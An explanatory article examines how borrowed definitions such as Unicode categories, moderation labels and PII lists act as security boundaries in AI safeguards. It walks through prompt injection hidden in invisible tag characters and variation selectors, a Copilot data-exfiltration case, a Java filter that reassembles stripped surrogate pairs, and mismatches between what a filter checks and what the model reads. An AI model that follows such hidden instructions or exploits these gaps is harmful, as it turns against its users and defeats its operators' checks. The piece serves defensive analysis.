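# Off-the-shelf category definitions used as security boundaries in AI safeguards

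## What a category definition does inside an AI safeguard

An AI safeguard is any component that inspects, changes or blocks what goes into or comes out of an AI model. A bank's chatbot, for instance, may have one safeguard that refuses requests for help with violence and another that hides phone numbers in replies. Each needs a definition of what it acts on, such as what counts as violence or what a phone number looks like. Developers often take these definitions from elsewhere, including the Unicode standard for encoding text, label lists used in comment moderation, and catalogues of personal data written with privacy law in mind.

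A borrowed category is a definition that a safeguard reuses to decide what to block. The people who wrote it had another purpose, such as displaying text properly, searching it, or complying with a statute, and mostly did not have an opponent in mind. Someone trying to get past the safeguard can use whatever the definition leaves out.

### One message through the pipeline

A typical chatbot deployment passes a user's message through text clean-up, a tokenizer, a guard model, the main model and an output filter.

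The message arrives as a series of code points, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters (U+0041 is capital A). Unicode also gives each code point one general category, such as letter, mark, symbol or format character. The clean-up step may delete every character in some category. It may also normalize the text, which means converting different encodings of the same content to a single form. For example, an é can be one code point or a plain e followed by an accent. Both operations use tables that the Unicode Consortium wrote for text software in general.

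Language models work on numbers, so a tokenizer splits the text into words and word fragments and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Developers choose that vocabulary to make the model efficient, as *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, and they may lower-case the text or change its punctuation first. The guard model and the main model may well use different tokenizers. For *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), researchers ran 100 random token sequences from DeBERTa, a text-classification model, through the tokenizer of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, and got about 1.7 times as many tokens, so 20 became roughly 35. The difference may be smaller for ordinary sentences.

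A guard model is a classifier that screens the prompts or outputs of another model. A classifier is a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs into classes, and its label scheme is the fixed list of classes it can assign. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails software includes a sample configuration whose input moderation check has two labels, "hate" and "violence". The developer picks the labels by name, but whoever built the classifier decides what they cover. Some checks run before the main model receives the message, and others run alongside it. If a check crashes, the software by default continues as if the check had found nothing, unless the developer turns on a stricter mode.

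The main model then writes its answer. Much of the filtering around it exists because it receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, which is a weakness. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in the model's input, such as in a web page the user has asked it to summarize, so that the model follows that text as an instruction. Microsoft (2025) lists theft of the user's data and unwanted actions under the user's credentials among the possible results.

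The output filter runs last. In the same sample configuration, it looks for email addresses and phone numbers, two kinds of PII (personally identifiable information, meaning data that can be tied to a particular person). According to *Contains PII*, OpenAI's documentation for this check, the filter uses Presidio, a Microsoft library with its own list of entity types. OpenAI added a few types that Presidio's defaults lack, such as card security codes, and a step that normalizes unusual character forms. NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit also uses Presidio, for both inputs and outputs, so a gap in Presidio's list can affect both companies' safeguards.

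*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents a model with input and output filters as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt. A harmful request succeeds only if the input filter passes the prompt, the model complies, and the output filter passes the response.

### When a definition becomes a security boundary

The term "security boundary" comes from ordinary computer security, where some writers prefer "trust boundary", as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* notes. In its servicing criteria for Windows, Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between code and data with different levels of trust. The standard example is the separation between the core of the operating system and the programs that users run. If someone finds a sufficiently serious way across a boundary, Microsoft intends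 to issue a fix. It makes no such promise for what it calls defense-in-depth features, which make attacks harder but may have limits by design. One of these is User Account Control, the Windows feature that asks for consent before system-wide changes.

For AI safeguards, a security boundary can be defined loosely as a rule that someone relies on to hold even when a person tries to get past it. Whether a rule is a boundary therefore depends on how a product uses it. A search engine may delete format characters only to clean up text, but the same deletion is a security boundary in an email assistant that depends on it to keep out hidden instructions.

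In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler (2025) argued that guardrails are statistical, belong to defense in depth and offer no "hard" guarantees. That seems right about what guard models can do, but people may use them differently. If an assistant can read private mail and only a filter stands between that mail and a hostile web page, the filter is the security boundary, whatever its makers intended. Microsoft's own defense against prompt injection backs up the detector with other measures, including fixed blocks on known ways to smuggle data out.

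### Missing coverage

Let H be the set of inputs that a safeguard must stop, and S the set that its category selects. Inputs in H but outside S are false negatives, which the safeguard misses. Inputs in S but outside H are false positives, harmless items that the safeguard blocks or flags anyway. With a perfect category, S would equal H. There is no particular reason to expect this of a borrowed category, because its makers designed it to select some other set.

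H also changes between deployments, while S stays the same. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dating talk, which may be fine in a product for adults and unacceptable in one for children. A classifier with one fixed definition of dating content will be wrong for one of the two products.

People usually score a filter by running it on a collection of bad inputs and reporting the share it catches. This number can be badly misleading for a security boundary. Suppose there are ten ways to write the same forbidden request, and all of them work equally well on the main model. If the filter covers nine, an attacker can still use the tenth.

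- It stops 90% of senders who choose a channel at random.
- It stops none of the senders who know about the tenth.
- A sender who knows only that a gap exists, and who can keep trying, finds it after 5.5 attempts on average and ten at most.

Average coverage is the sum of p(x) over all x in both H and S, where p(x) is the share of bad traffic that takes the form x. Worst-case coverage is 1 if all of H is inside S and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses p. If one sender in a hundred knows that the tenth channel is uncovered and the rest choose at random, the average barely drops, since the filter still stops 0.99 × 0.9 = 89.1% of attempts. Covering 99 channels out of 100 raises the average to 99% but leaves the worst case at 0, though a blind search then takes about nine times as long.

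Real filters can be this uneven. In tests by Xin and colleagues with the open model Mistral-7B as the main model, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 100% of the prompts from one type of attack and 3% of those from another, a difference that the average of about 51% hides. Of the second type, 64% also got past the check on the output. Getting past a filter doesn't mean an attack succeeds, since this type drew a harmful answer 42% of the time with no filter at all. The researchers also found that nearly every type of attack could be detected by at least one of the filters they tried, so the gaps differed from filter to filter. That is an argument for stacking filters, but Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that stacking helps to the extent that the layers fail on different inputs. Among seven safeguards, they found no pair that clearly did.

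Enlarging S until it contains H would fix this, but the larger S tends to include harmless inputs too. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) retrained a detector on the attack pages that had been getting past it. The detector protects web agents, which are AI programs that browse and click on a user's behalf. After retraining, the share of successful attacks fell from 91.5% to 0% with one kind of agent and from 87.0% to 0% with another. But on similar pages with legitimate notices in place of the malicious pop-ups, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% with the first agent and to 76.7% with the second. A user of the second agent would probably switch the detector off at that rate.

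### Differing readings

A filter with a perfect definition can still fail if it and the main model receive different text, which often happens. The discussion so far has assumed that they receive the same text.

The text that a filter checks can differ from the text that finally reaches the model. The filter blocks an input if the checked text falls within the category definition, but harm follows if the text that reaches the model is harmful. Even if the definition covers exactly the harmful texts, an input gets through whenever the checked text is harmless and the text that reaches the model is not.

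Security engineers knew this problem well before language models. In 2010, the Unicode Consortium's report *Unicode Security Considerations* described a "gatekeeper" that checks incoming data, after which every other component assumes the data is safe. Suppose the gatekeeper looks for the sensitive command "delete". If somebody sends "DELETE", the gatekeeper finds no match, and a later component converts the text to lower case, which produces the command. The same thing happens if a stray character splits the word in two and a later process silently removes it, so the Consortium advised programmers to replace bad characters with a visible substitute instead of removing them. According to a notice on the report, the Consortium has not maintained it since 2014. Newer standards supersede some of its recommendations, but the argument about the gatekeeper doesn't depend on those.

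An AI pipeline has several places where f and g can differ. Clean-up may run after the filter. A tokenizer may discard information. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) traced errors in classifiers of sentence meaning to emoji that the tokenizer had replaced with a generic "unknown" token, and extra training could not recover the lost information. Guard models may also read a long prompt in pieces while the main model reads it whole. This is an ordinary engineering shortcut, but it becomes fragile when "repurposed as a safety boundary" (*Prompt Overflow*, 2026).

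The two problems need different repairs. If the definition misses items, it needs to be improved. If the filter and the model process the input differently, a longer list of forbidden items may do nothing, because the forbidden item isn't present when the filter runs. The developer has to reorder the steps so that the filter checks what the model will actually receive. Microsoft summarizes this as "normalize before you match" in a warning about phishing emails that used Unicode's invisible tag characters to split words.

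### Why developers borrow

The most obvious reason to use an off-the-shelf definition is that writing a list of personal-data types or a table of equivalent characters takes specialists and a lot of time, and a good one is usually available to download.

Off-the-shelf definitions are also easier to maintain. Unicode keeps adding characters, and a team that relies on the Unicode Consortium's tables gets the additions with each new version. The Consortium told programmers who use character properties for security matching to keep those properties up to date.

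Shared definitions also make results comparable. Nandwana and colleagues complain that developers often train and test guard models on private datasets, so outsiders can't compare the models. A public benchmark with a public label scheme solves this problem, but it also gives developers a reason to adopt the benchmark's labels, or those of older comment-moderation services, whether or not the labels fit the product.

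Legal cover is harder to document, since few companies would write it down. A practitioner's post, 

indepth.dev's *Building Model Armor*, comes closest. Its author observes that when a compliance team asks why a system blocked a request, a match against a fixed rule is an answer, while a classifier's score makes for a harder conversation. The point seems to carry over to borrowed categories: "we used the standard list" is easier to defend than "we made up our own", even where the homemade list would have caught more.

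### A precedent: Spotify's usernames

The music service Spotify experienced both kinds of failure with a borrowed definition, though no AI was involved. In June 2013, it published an account of what happened over an Easter weekend some years earlier.

Spotify let people use almost any Unicode character in a username. To prevent lookalike names, it converted each name to a canonical form, so that "BigBird" and "bigbird" both became "bigbird", and allowed only one account per canonical name. Lower-casing alone can't handle all of Unicode, but Spotify's engineers saw "no need to roll our own" method because the chat protocol XMPP already had one, called nodeprep. Spotify used Twisted, a Python framework that included nodeprep, for much of its backend.

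On Good Friday a user posted on the support forum that he and a friend could take over other people's accounts. The forum manager challenged him to try it on the manager's own account, and within minutes it had a new password. The method, with "bigbird" as a stand-in for the victim, went like this:

1. The attacker registered the name "bigbird" in small raised capitals, which are separate Unicode characters. Nodeprep turned them into ordinary capitals, "BIGBIRD". Nobody had that canonical name, so Spotify created the account.
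2. The attacker asked for a password reset. Spotify applied nodeprep once, again got "BIGBIRD", and mailed the link to the attacker.
3. When the attacker used the link, Spotify's software applied nodeprep a second time, to "BIGBIRD". This time the result was "bigbird", and the new password went to the victim's account.

Spotify had assumed that nodeprep was idempotent, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. This was true for the characters nodeprep was designed to handle, but it was specified for Unicode 3.2, which doesn't include the raised capitals. The specification includes an instruction to check the output but none to check the input, and neither Twisted's code nor Spotify's checked the input.

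The raised capitals were outside the range that nodeprep covered, so two steps of the same reset procedure matched the same name to different accounts.

A routine Python upgrade, the kind of free maintenance that makes borrowing a definition attractive, introduced the bug. Under Python 2.4, Twisted's code stopped with an error when it met a character outside Unicode 3.2. Python 2.5 changed the character-data module, and the code began returning wrong answers instead.

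Spotify first shut down account creation. A few hours later it reopened registration, but only for names already in canonical form. The lasting fix was a small wrapper that runs nodeprep twice and rejects any name for which the two results differ. This tests directly for the property Spotify needed, so nobody has to know which characters are in Unicode 3.2. Twisted repaired the library itself in version 11.0.0, and the release notes from Twisted (2011), dated 1 April, record that the nodeprep module "now always uses Unicode version 3.2". Spotify found a handful of compromised accounts.

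The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* now links to Spotify's story as a warning about idempotence and mismatched versions of Unicode libraries. A 2014 draft of the Consortium's security report has a short section, absent from the 2010 version, that warns of "severe problems for security" when programmers wrongly expect idempotence.

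## Unicode's invisible characters and the filters that strip them

Unlike the raised capitals that broke Spotify's password resets, some Unicode characters normally leave nothing on the screen. Security researchers have known since January 2024 that language models can follow instructions written in these characters. The obvious defense is to delete invisible characters before the text reaches the model, but developers need a definition of "invisible" to do that, and Unicode doesn't have one. Its closest equivalents are the general category and the default-ignorable property, which both leave out some invisible characters.

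### General categories and the default-ignorable property

Unicode has 30 general categories, in seven groups: letters, marks (such as accents), numbers, punctuation, symbols, separators (mostly spaces) and a leftover group named "other". A character's category records what it does in text, so that a program can find words by looking for runs of letters and marks. It doesn't record whether the character has a visible shape.

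Two categories in the leftover group, "control" and "format", sound as if they might mean "invisible". "Control" is much narrower than its name suggests. The Unicode Consortium's chapter *Special Areas and Format Characters* lists 65 control codes, all included for compatibility with older standards. They include the tab and the line feed, and the Consortium leaves the meaning of most of the others to the programs that use them. A filter that deletes control characters will therefore run lines together, unless the developer makes exceptions, and will miss every invisible character that Unicode added later. "Format" characters affect how their neighbors appear or behave. One example is the soft hyphen, which marks where a word may break at the end of a line.

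When software can't draw a character, it usually shows a placeholder, such as an empty box, so that readers know something is missing. For a character with no shape of its own, the box would only be clutter. Under the Unicode Consortium's *Implementation Guidelines*, as of version 17.0, software should therefore draw nothing for an unsupported character that has the default-ignorable property. The Consortium also gave this property to an entire range of 4,096 code points, most of them still unassigned, so that software written today will skip any characters added there later.

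"Ignorable" refers only to display. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Conformance* chapter, deleting characters that a program can't interpret changes the interpretation of the text, so a program that purports not to change it may not delete them. Software meant to preserve the text therefore passes these characters along without displaying them. This is right for an email program that handles Persian or Hindi without fully supporting either. But when such software passes text to a language model, the tokenizer receives characters that the user can't see. If a product relies on a person to approve text before an assistant acts on it, that person serves as the filter but sees only part of the text the model receives.

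The table shows how filters treat five characters. The "control" column is for a filter that uses Unicode's "control" category. The last column is for Python's built-in test for printable characters, which treats everything in the "other" and "separator" groups as non-printing, except the ordinary space.

| Character | General category | Default-ignorable? | Filter on "control" | Python's "non-printing" |
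| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag letter A (U+E0041) | format | yes | misses it | catches it |
| Variation selector 1 (U+FE00) | mark | yes | misses it | misses it |
| Hangul filler (U+3164) | letter | yes | misses it | misses it |
| Braille blank (U+2800) | symbol | no | misses it | misses it |
| Zero-width joiner (U+200D) | format | yes | misses it | catches it |

"Non-printing" has no settled meaning. The Consortium's guidelines for regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, classify format characters as printable, so a filter built on that definition would miss all five. Two teams could both write "remove non-printing characters" in a design document and build different filters.

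The categories can seem odd because they reflect a character's role rather than its appearance. A variation selector selects a particular form of the character before it. The Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences* page gives the example of a not-equals sign, which can have a slanted or a vertical slash. The selector is classed as a mark because it attaches to the preceding character much as an accent does. The Hangul filler stands in for a missing part of a Korean syllable, and it is classed as a letter because the parts of Korean syllables are letters. The Braille blank is a cell with no raised dots, and it is classed as a symbol like the other Braille patterns. It isn't default-ignorable because software should display it as an empty space one cell wide.

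The zero-width joiner is hard to filter because it has legitimate uses. In Indic scripts, writers use it after certain consonants to request a shortened "half-form". It also joins several emoji into one, as in pictures of families. Both it and the zero-width non-joiner are format characters, and Persian spelling requires the non-joiner in many common words. A filter that deletes all format characters would stop tag characters but also damage ordinary Persian text.

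Deleting every default-ignorable character would catch four of the five and do the same damage. A better list of characters can't fully solve this, because a category only sorts characters, and the safeguard has to stop a particular use of them. The same joiner is correct in a Hindi word and suspicious in a long run of joiners in the middle of an English sentence.

### How the tag block came to matter

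The tag block is a range of 128 code points, from U+E0000 to U+E007F. It includes an invisible counterpart for each of the basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks. The Unicode Consortium created it so that plain text could carry labels, mainly to identify its language, where no markup language such as HTML was available. This use never became important. In its chart for the block, the Consortium now marks the character that begins a language label as deprecated and strongly discourages such labels. The block's remaining legitimate use is in a few flag emoji, including those of England, Scotland and Wales.

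On January 11, 2024, the security researcher Riley Goodside posted a demonstration on Twitter in which ChatGPT followed instructions written in tag characters. According to Cisco's account of the technique, another user soon pointed out that Grok, Twitter's own model, was also affected, and the researcher Rich Harang traced the cause to the tokenizer. When a tokenizer has no entry for a rare character, it commonly falls back on the bytes that encode it, and the bytes of the tag characters follow the same order as the letters they mirror. A model trained on enormous amounts of text can apparently recover the letters from that pattern.

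Cisco was mostly worried about text that the user hadn't typed. An attacker might hide instructions in a document that an assistant will read, or in a prompt shared online for others to copy and paste. There was little evidence at the time that anyone but researchers had used the technique. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models, all since superseded. The models followed invisible instructions far more often when they could run code, but rarely when nothing in the prompt hinted at hidden text.

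Cisco suggested two simple defenses. The first deletes every code point in the tag block, which also breaks some flag emoji. The second is a detection rule that searches for the two bytes that begin every tag character in UTF-8, the usual text encoding on the web. It raises an alert when they occur more than ten times, because Cisco expected real hidden instructions to be longer than ten characters.

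The byte rule covers more than its name, "UnicodeTags", suggests. The two bytes it looks for begin the encoding of all 4,096 code points in the default-ignorable range, which includes the 128 in the tag block and 240 of the variation selectors. The rule therefore helps catch hidden messages written with those selectors, but it would also flag a Japanese document with more than ten rare character variants, such as a list of family names, as containing tags.

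### Three vendors' responses

Companies disagreed about whose problem this was. Microsoft treated one version of it as a vulnerability in its own product. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had reported that a hostile email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant hide a user's private data in a link by writing the data in tag characters. When Rehberger published the finding in August 2024, Microsoft had already fixed the vulnerability. Copilot no longer displayed such links, although Microsoft didn't explain exactly what it had changed.

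In that case the invisible characters were in the model's output, so a filter on incoming text would not have removed them. Blocking the link stops the data from leaving by that route, however the attacker encodes it. But it does not stop hidden instructions with other aims, such as producing a misleading summary.

Google took the opposite view in 2025. The security firm FireTail reported that Google's Gemini assistant followed instructions in tag characters. According to the news site BleepingComputer, Google declined to treat this as a security bug because an attacker could exploit it only through social engineering, or tricking a person. This position has some merit, since models sometimes follow instructions planted in visible text too, and removing the tag block doesn't fix that underlying weakness. But social engineering normally works by showing a person something persuasive, and tag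 characters are invisible. If an assistant reads incoming mail or calendar invitations by itself, an attack may not require any mistake by the user.

*Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, addresses customers who build their own applications on its servers. It describes an assistant that summarizes an email and, because of a hidden instruction in it, also deletes the whole inbox. AWS's engineers had found in tests that models and programming languages can interpret the same characters in "dramatically different ways", so what a filter checks can differ from what the model reads. They call protection against character smuggling fundamental for critical applications, but also tell customers to keep their other defenses against prompt injection. AWS probably differs from Google partly because it can't know what a customer's assistant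 has permission to do, so it has reason to plan for one that can delete an inbox.

AWS offers customers a choice between cleaning the text and blocking it. A short piece of code cleans the text by deleting the tag characters, which turns some flag emoji into plain black flags. To block the text, customers use denied topics, a feature of AWS's guardrail product. A denied topic is normally a subject of conversation, such as investment advice, that the customer describes in a sentence or two with some sample phrases. AWS reuses the feature to describe a range of code points, so this option also relies on a category designed for another purpose. AWS advises customers to test it on their expected traffic first to check for false positives.

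### Why one clean-up pass can fail

Much of AWS's guidance concerns a flaw in a Java filter commonly recommended online. The filter goes through the text once and copies every character outside the tag block. It fails because of how Java stores text.

Java uses UTF-16, which encodes text in 16-bit units. One unit can take 65,536 values, which is too few for Unicode, so UTF-16 encodes each code point beyond the first 65,536 as a surrogate pair. A pair consists of a leading unit from one reserved set of 1,024 values followed by a trailing unit from another set of 1,024, which gives 1,048,576 combinations. Neither half is a character by itself. Tag characters are all in this higher range, so Java stores each of them as a pair.

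Suppose a text contains a stray leading half, then a complete tag character, then a stray trailing half.

1. The filter reaches the stray leading half. This isn't a tag character, so the filter copies it.
2. It recognizes the tag character and drops it.
3. It copies the stray trailing half.

The two strays are now next to each other in the output, where they form a surrogate pair that encodes a tag character, which the filter was supposed to remove. This is the gatekeeper problem again, at the level of storage units. Like Spotify's nodeprep, the filter isn't idempotent.

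AWS's corrected version repeats the pass until the text stops changing, and it also deletes stray halves. Either measure alone would prevent this failure in Java. Deleting the stray halves leaves nothing to join, so the repeated pass is redundant in AWS's code. AWS has another reason to delete them, since many models can rejoin adjacent halves themselves. In Python a single pass is enough, because Python doesn't combine separate halves into a character.

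A stricter filter could reject the message instead of repairing it. According to the Unicode Consortium's guidelines, well-formed UTF-16 never contains a stray half, so finding one means something has gone wrong. The cause may not be an attack, because software that cuts a long text at an arbitrary position can split a pair by accident. A filter that rejects all malformed text would therefore also reject a few innocent messages.

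The corrected Java code has a false-positive problem that AWS doesn't list among its limitations. To test whether a code point is a stray half of a surrogate pair, the code keeps only the last 16 bits and checks whether the result is in the surrogate range. Some ordinary characters also meet this test, so the filter will delete the whole Sutton SignWriting block, which people use to write sign languages, along with some rare Chinese characters and 2,048 of the 11,328 characters in the ancient Seal script that Unicode added in September 2026. Few chatbots will receive any of these characters, but if a sign-language teacher wrote to one in SignWriting, the filter would remove all of it.

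The denied-topic settings also contain an error. AWS supplies five sample phrases for tag characters in surrogate form, but all five decode to variation selectors. The written definition beside them gives the correct range, so it's hard to say how much the error matters in practice. Security engineers made it while writing about this very subject, which suggests that the tag block is harder to handle correctly than its simple range makes it look.

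### The March 2026 proposal

The Unicode Consortium's immediate problem was that outside groups had proposed attaching invisible metadata to plain text using variation selectors, relying on software not to display them. The standard already described a variation sequence as two characters, but it had no clear requirement for how software should handle several selectors in a row, or a selector with nothing to modify. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed one in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (L2/26-070), dated March 16.

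Under the proposal, a variation sequence is exactly one base character followed by one selector. The base must be a graphic character (a letter, mark, number, punctuation mark, symbol or space) and can't itself be a selector. Further conditions ensure that normalization leaves it in place. If two selectors follow the letter A, the first belongs to a sequence and the second is "misplaced". A selector at the start of a line is also misplaced.

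The proposal then extended this idea to default-ignorable characters in general. It defined a misplaced one as a character in a context where software can't reasonably interpret it, with eight criteria:

- a variation selector outside a variation sequence
- a tag character that isn't part of a valid emoji sequence
- a character identical to the one before it, such as a second zero-width joiner in a row (tag characters are exempt, because a region code may repeat a letter)
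- a Hangul filler with no real Hangul character beside it
- an invisible musical "begin" or "end" control with no musical symbol beside it
- a shorthand control with no character from the Duployan shorthand script beside it
- a combining grapheme joiner, another invisible mark, that isn't between letters or combining marks
- any unassigned or deprecated character, wherever it appears

For these characters, Freytag and colleagues reversed the usual display rule. They said software should show a misplaced character as the missing glyph, normally an empty box, so that the user knows something is there, rather than interpret the character or silently ignore it. They gave security as the reason and named prompt injection among the attacks that misplaced characters make possible.

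This is much closer to what a safeguard needs than a general category is, because the criteria take context into account. A filter that removed only misplaced characters would strip tag characters from a hidden sentence but keep them in the flag of Wales. It would also leave Persian spelling intact.

The criteria still miss some ways of hiding messages. They never count the Braille blank as misplaced, because it isn't default-ignorable. A single zero-width joiner between two English letters meets none of the eight criteria. Stricter rules for joiners would be hard to write, because the standard prescribes a run of three alternating joiners and non-joiners to connect two letters without merging them into a single shape.

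There is also a gap for variation selectors. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of the sequences that have a defined effect, but the proposal doesn't count a selector as misplaced merely because its sequence is unlisted. Software is supposed to draw the base character of an unlisted sequence as usual and not display the selector, because a later version of Unicode might define the sequence, and older software would otherwise show boxes in new documents. A filter in front of a language model could instead keep only the listed sequences, but its developers would then need to update the lists every year. The Consortium's *BETA Unicode 18.0.0* notes list 27 new sequences, most of them for the strokes that make up Chinese characters.

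### What Unicode 18.0 adopted

The Unicode Technical Committee, which decides what goes into the standard, considered a revised version of the proposal in April. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026) record a disagreement about how far to go. Mark Davis, one of the proposal's three named authors, wanted stronger language on making misplaced selectors visible and more recommendations on tag characters. Markus Scherer, another named author, replied that earlier drafts with stronger wording and a broader scope had failed to win agreement in the working group because too many problematic edge cases came up. Peter Constable argued that the broader problem of invisible characters was important but separate from the metadata problem, and more complicated. A member of the public had objected that the March text restricted shorthand controls too much.

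In March, Freytag and colleagues asked the committee to adopt a formal definition of a misplaced default-ignorable character. The committee's April decision was narrower. It lists definitions only for variation selectors, bases and sequences, and adds updated guidance on the abuse of default-ignorable characters "in general, but Variation Selectors in particular".

Unicode 18.0 came out on September 16, 2026. All the changes described in the Unicode Consortium's *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (2026) concern variation selectors. The standard now clarifies which uses of them conform and recommends that software make the others visible. The Consortium gives AI as the reason, citing research in which sequences of invisible selectors were used to attack AI applications. The announcement contains nothing about tag characters, Hangul fillers or joiners.

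A developer who upgrades to the new version gets little of this automatically. The March proposal changed definitions and display advice but not the characters' categories, so a filter that deletes format characters will still miss variation selectors, which are categorized as marks. The advice to show a box can help only when someone is looking at the screen, such as a person about to paste a prompt from a website. An assistant that works through a mailbox overnight receives the same code points whether or not a program would display them, so the developer still has to write a rule that checks the text before it reaches the model.

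## Microsoft's 2026 email rule for Unicode tag characters

Microsoft was already running a rule of this kind on email by February 2026. In *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) report that Microsoft's researchers were looking for hidden instructions to AI assistants and found an ordinary phishing campaign instead. Hiding text in tag characters is usually called "ASCII smuggling" because the characters mirror ASCII, the basic character set.

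The researchers wrote the rule while working on prompt injection protection for Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email security product. It was a hunting rule, which picks out messages for people to examine. A false positive therefore mostly took up some of the researchers' time, whereas in a blocking rule it would have stopped a customer from receiving an email.

### The first version

The first version of the rule flagged any message with a code point in the tag block (U+E0000 to U+E007F). This was a reasonable start, since an ordinary email rarely needs these characters. But the rule kept catching a small group of legitimate messages, and Microsoft found that they all contained the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales.

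Most flag emoji don't use the tag block. *Unicode Emoji* (Davis and Holbrook, 2026), the part of the standard that covers emoji, defines a country's flag as a pair of special symbols that spell its two-letter code. England, Scotland and Wales share the United Kingdom's code, so their flags needed another encoding. A 2016 proposal from the Unicode Consortium reused the tag characters to spell longer codes for parts of countries, and let each platform decide which of these flags to support. As of 2026, the standard accepts codes for many regions, including California and Normandy, but recommends only the three British flags for general use.

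### Decoding the flag of Wales

The flag of Wales looks like a single character but consists of seven code points. A program that supports it works through them in order:

1. The first code point is U+1F3F4, the black flag emoji. This is the base, which the following characters modify.
2. The next five are tag characters. Subtracting E0000 (in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation used for code points) from each one gives an ordinary letter, as the table shows.
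3. The last is U+E007F, the "cancel tag", which marks the end of the sequence.
4. The program looks up the five letters, "gbwls", in the Unicode Consortium's list of region codes. It finds Wales ("wls") within the United Kingdom ("gb") and draws the Welsh flag.

| Tag character | After subtracting E0000 | Letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U+E0067 | U+0067 | g |
| U+E0062 | U+0062 | b |
| U+E0077 | U+0077 | w |
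| U+E006C | U+006C | l |
| U+E0073 | U+0073 | s |

A program that knows nothing about tag sequences shows a plain black flag, because it draws nothing for the other six code points.

Those six characters are all in the tag block, so the first version of the rule treated the flag as smuggled text. This was partly right, because the flag does contain a hidden ASCII word, "gbwls". But unlike with a hidden instruction, the Unicode Consortium has published what "gbwls" means and where it may appear, and a rule based only on a range of code points can't account for either.

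### Blocks, sequences and exceptions

Microsoft repaired the rule by excluding the three flags. A more general repair would exclude every valid tag sequence, as Freytag and colleagues did in their March proposal. Davis and Holbrook also distinguish valid sequences from merely well-formed ones. A well-formed sequence is an emoji followed by one or more tag characters and the cancel tag, whatever the tags spell. A valid sequence must also have the black flag as its base, use only digits and lower-case letters, spell a code on the list, and be no longer than 32 code points in total.

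The table shows what each version of the rule would flag.

| Text in the email | Any tag character | All but three flags | All but valid sequences | All but well-formed sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag of Wales | flags it | ignores it | ignores it | ignores it |
| Flag of California | flags it | flags it | ignores it | ignores it |
| Black flag with a made-up region code | flags it | flags it | flags it | ignores it |
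| Lone tag character inside a word | flags it | flags it | flags it | flags it |

For email, excluding three flags is probably enough. Few people can type the flag of California, and a list of three is easy to check. But someone has to edit the rule if the Consortium ever recommends a fourth flag. Excluding all valid sequences avoids this but requires the current list of region codes.

A developer could easily make the mistake of exempting every well-formed tag sequence. Davis and Holbrook supply a short search pattern for finding possible emoji quickly, but it checks only the form of tag sequences. They explain that it also matches things that aren't emoji, which a validity test should then filter out. Omitting that test causes an occasional odd picture in software that displays text, but in a security rule it would exempt any hidden text that had the right beginning and end.

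### What the tuned rule found

Most of the hits that remained after excluding the flags were still harmless. They came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers forwarding or testing messages that contained tag characters. These hits gave Microsoft a baseline for noticing a sudden rise.

On Sunday, February 8, 2026, the rule fired on about 21,000 messages. On Monday it fired on more than 1.3 million, about 62 times as many. The normal rise in mail volume after a weekend can't explain the jump. For the week before, Harper, in *Microsoft Exposes Sneaky Unicode Trick Hiding In Millions Of Emails*, read figures of 5,000 to 20,000 messages a day off Microsoft's chart.

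In the first phase, weekday volume ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million, peaking on February 26. One chart caption in the report puts the peak at over 2.3 million on February 11, and TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* treats the two dates as a contradiction. Both may be right, because that chart covers only about a week on either side of the start. By late March, weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80%. It dropped sharply after May 15 and continued at a low level into mid-June. The sender nearly stopped every weekend, as scheduled bulk mail often does.

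About 96% of the flagged volume came from finance-themed senders offering business loans and lines of credit. On February 9, Microsoft counted 148 of their domains. The 20 busiest had names made from just 28 words, including "capital", "boost" and "guardian".

The researchers found no instructions to an AI in a sample of the messages. The sender had put single tag characters inside words like "funding", so that the words looked normal to the recipient but didn't match a text search. The researchers checked only a sample, so a few of the millions of loan offers could still contain real prompt injections.

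The rule was meant to find emails that hide instructions from the reader, so these emails were false positives, and there were an enormous number of them. They were still worth finding because they were phishing. A rule that detects a technique flags every email that uses it, whatever the sender's purpose, and Microsoft was lucky that the main users of this technique were people it also wanted to stop.

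### Rarity as a detection signal

Microsoft recommends treating tag characters outside known flag emoji as a strong sign of abuse because they are rare in ordinary mail. Using them to make a message look innocent can therefore make it easier to detect. This is a good argument, but "low false positives" can mean two things here.

The rule flagged only a tiny share of legitimate email throughout, but the share of flagged email that was legitimate fell overnight. Through Sunday, February 8, most hits were harmless. If about 21,000 harmless messages a day continued to set off the rule, they made up less than 2% of the hits on Monday, February 9. A company that used the same rule to block mail would have blocked mostly harmless messages until that Monday, when almost everything it blocked would have been phishing. For a high-precision rule, Microsoft therefore advises combining the characters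 with the finance-themed sender names, and using details of how the mail was sent as supporting evidence.

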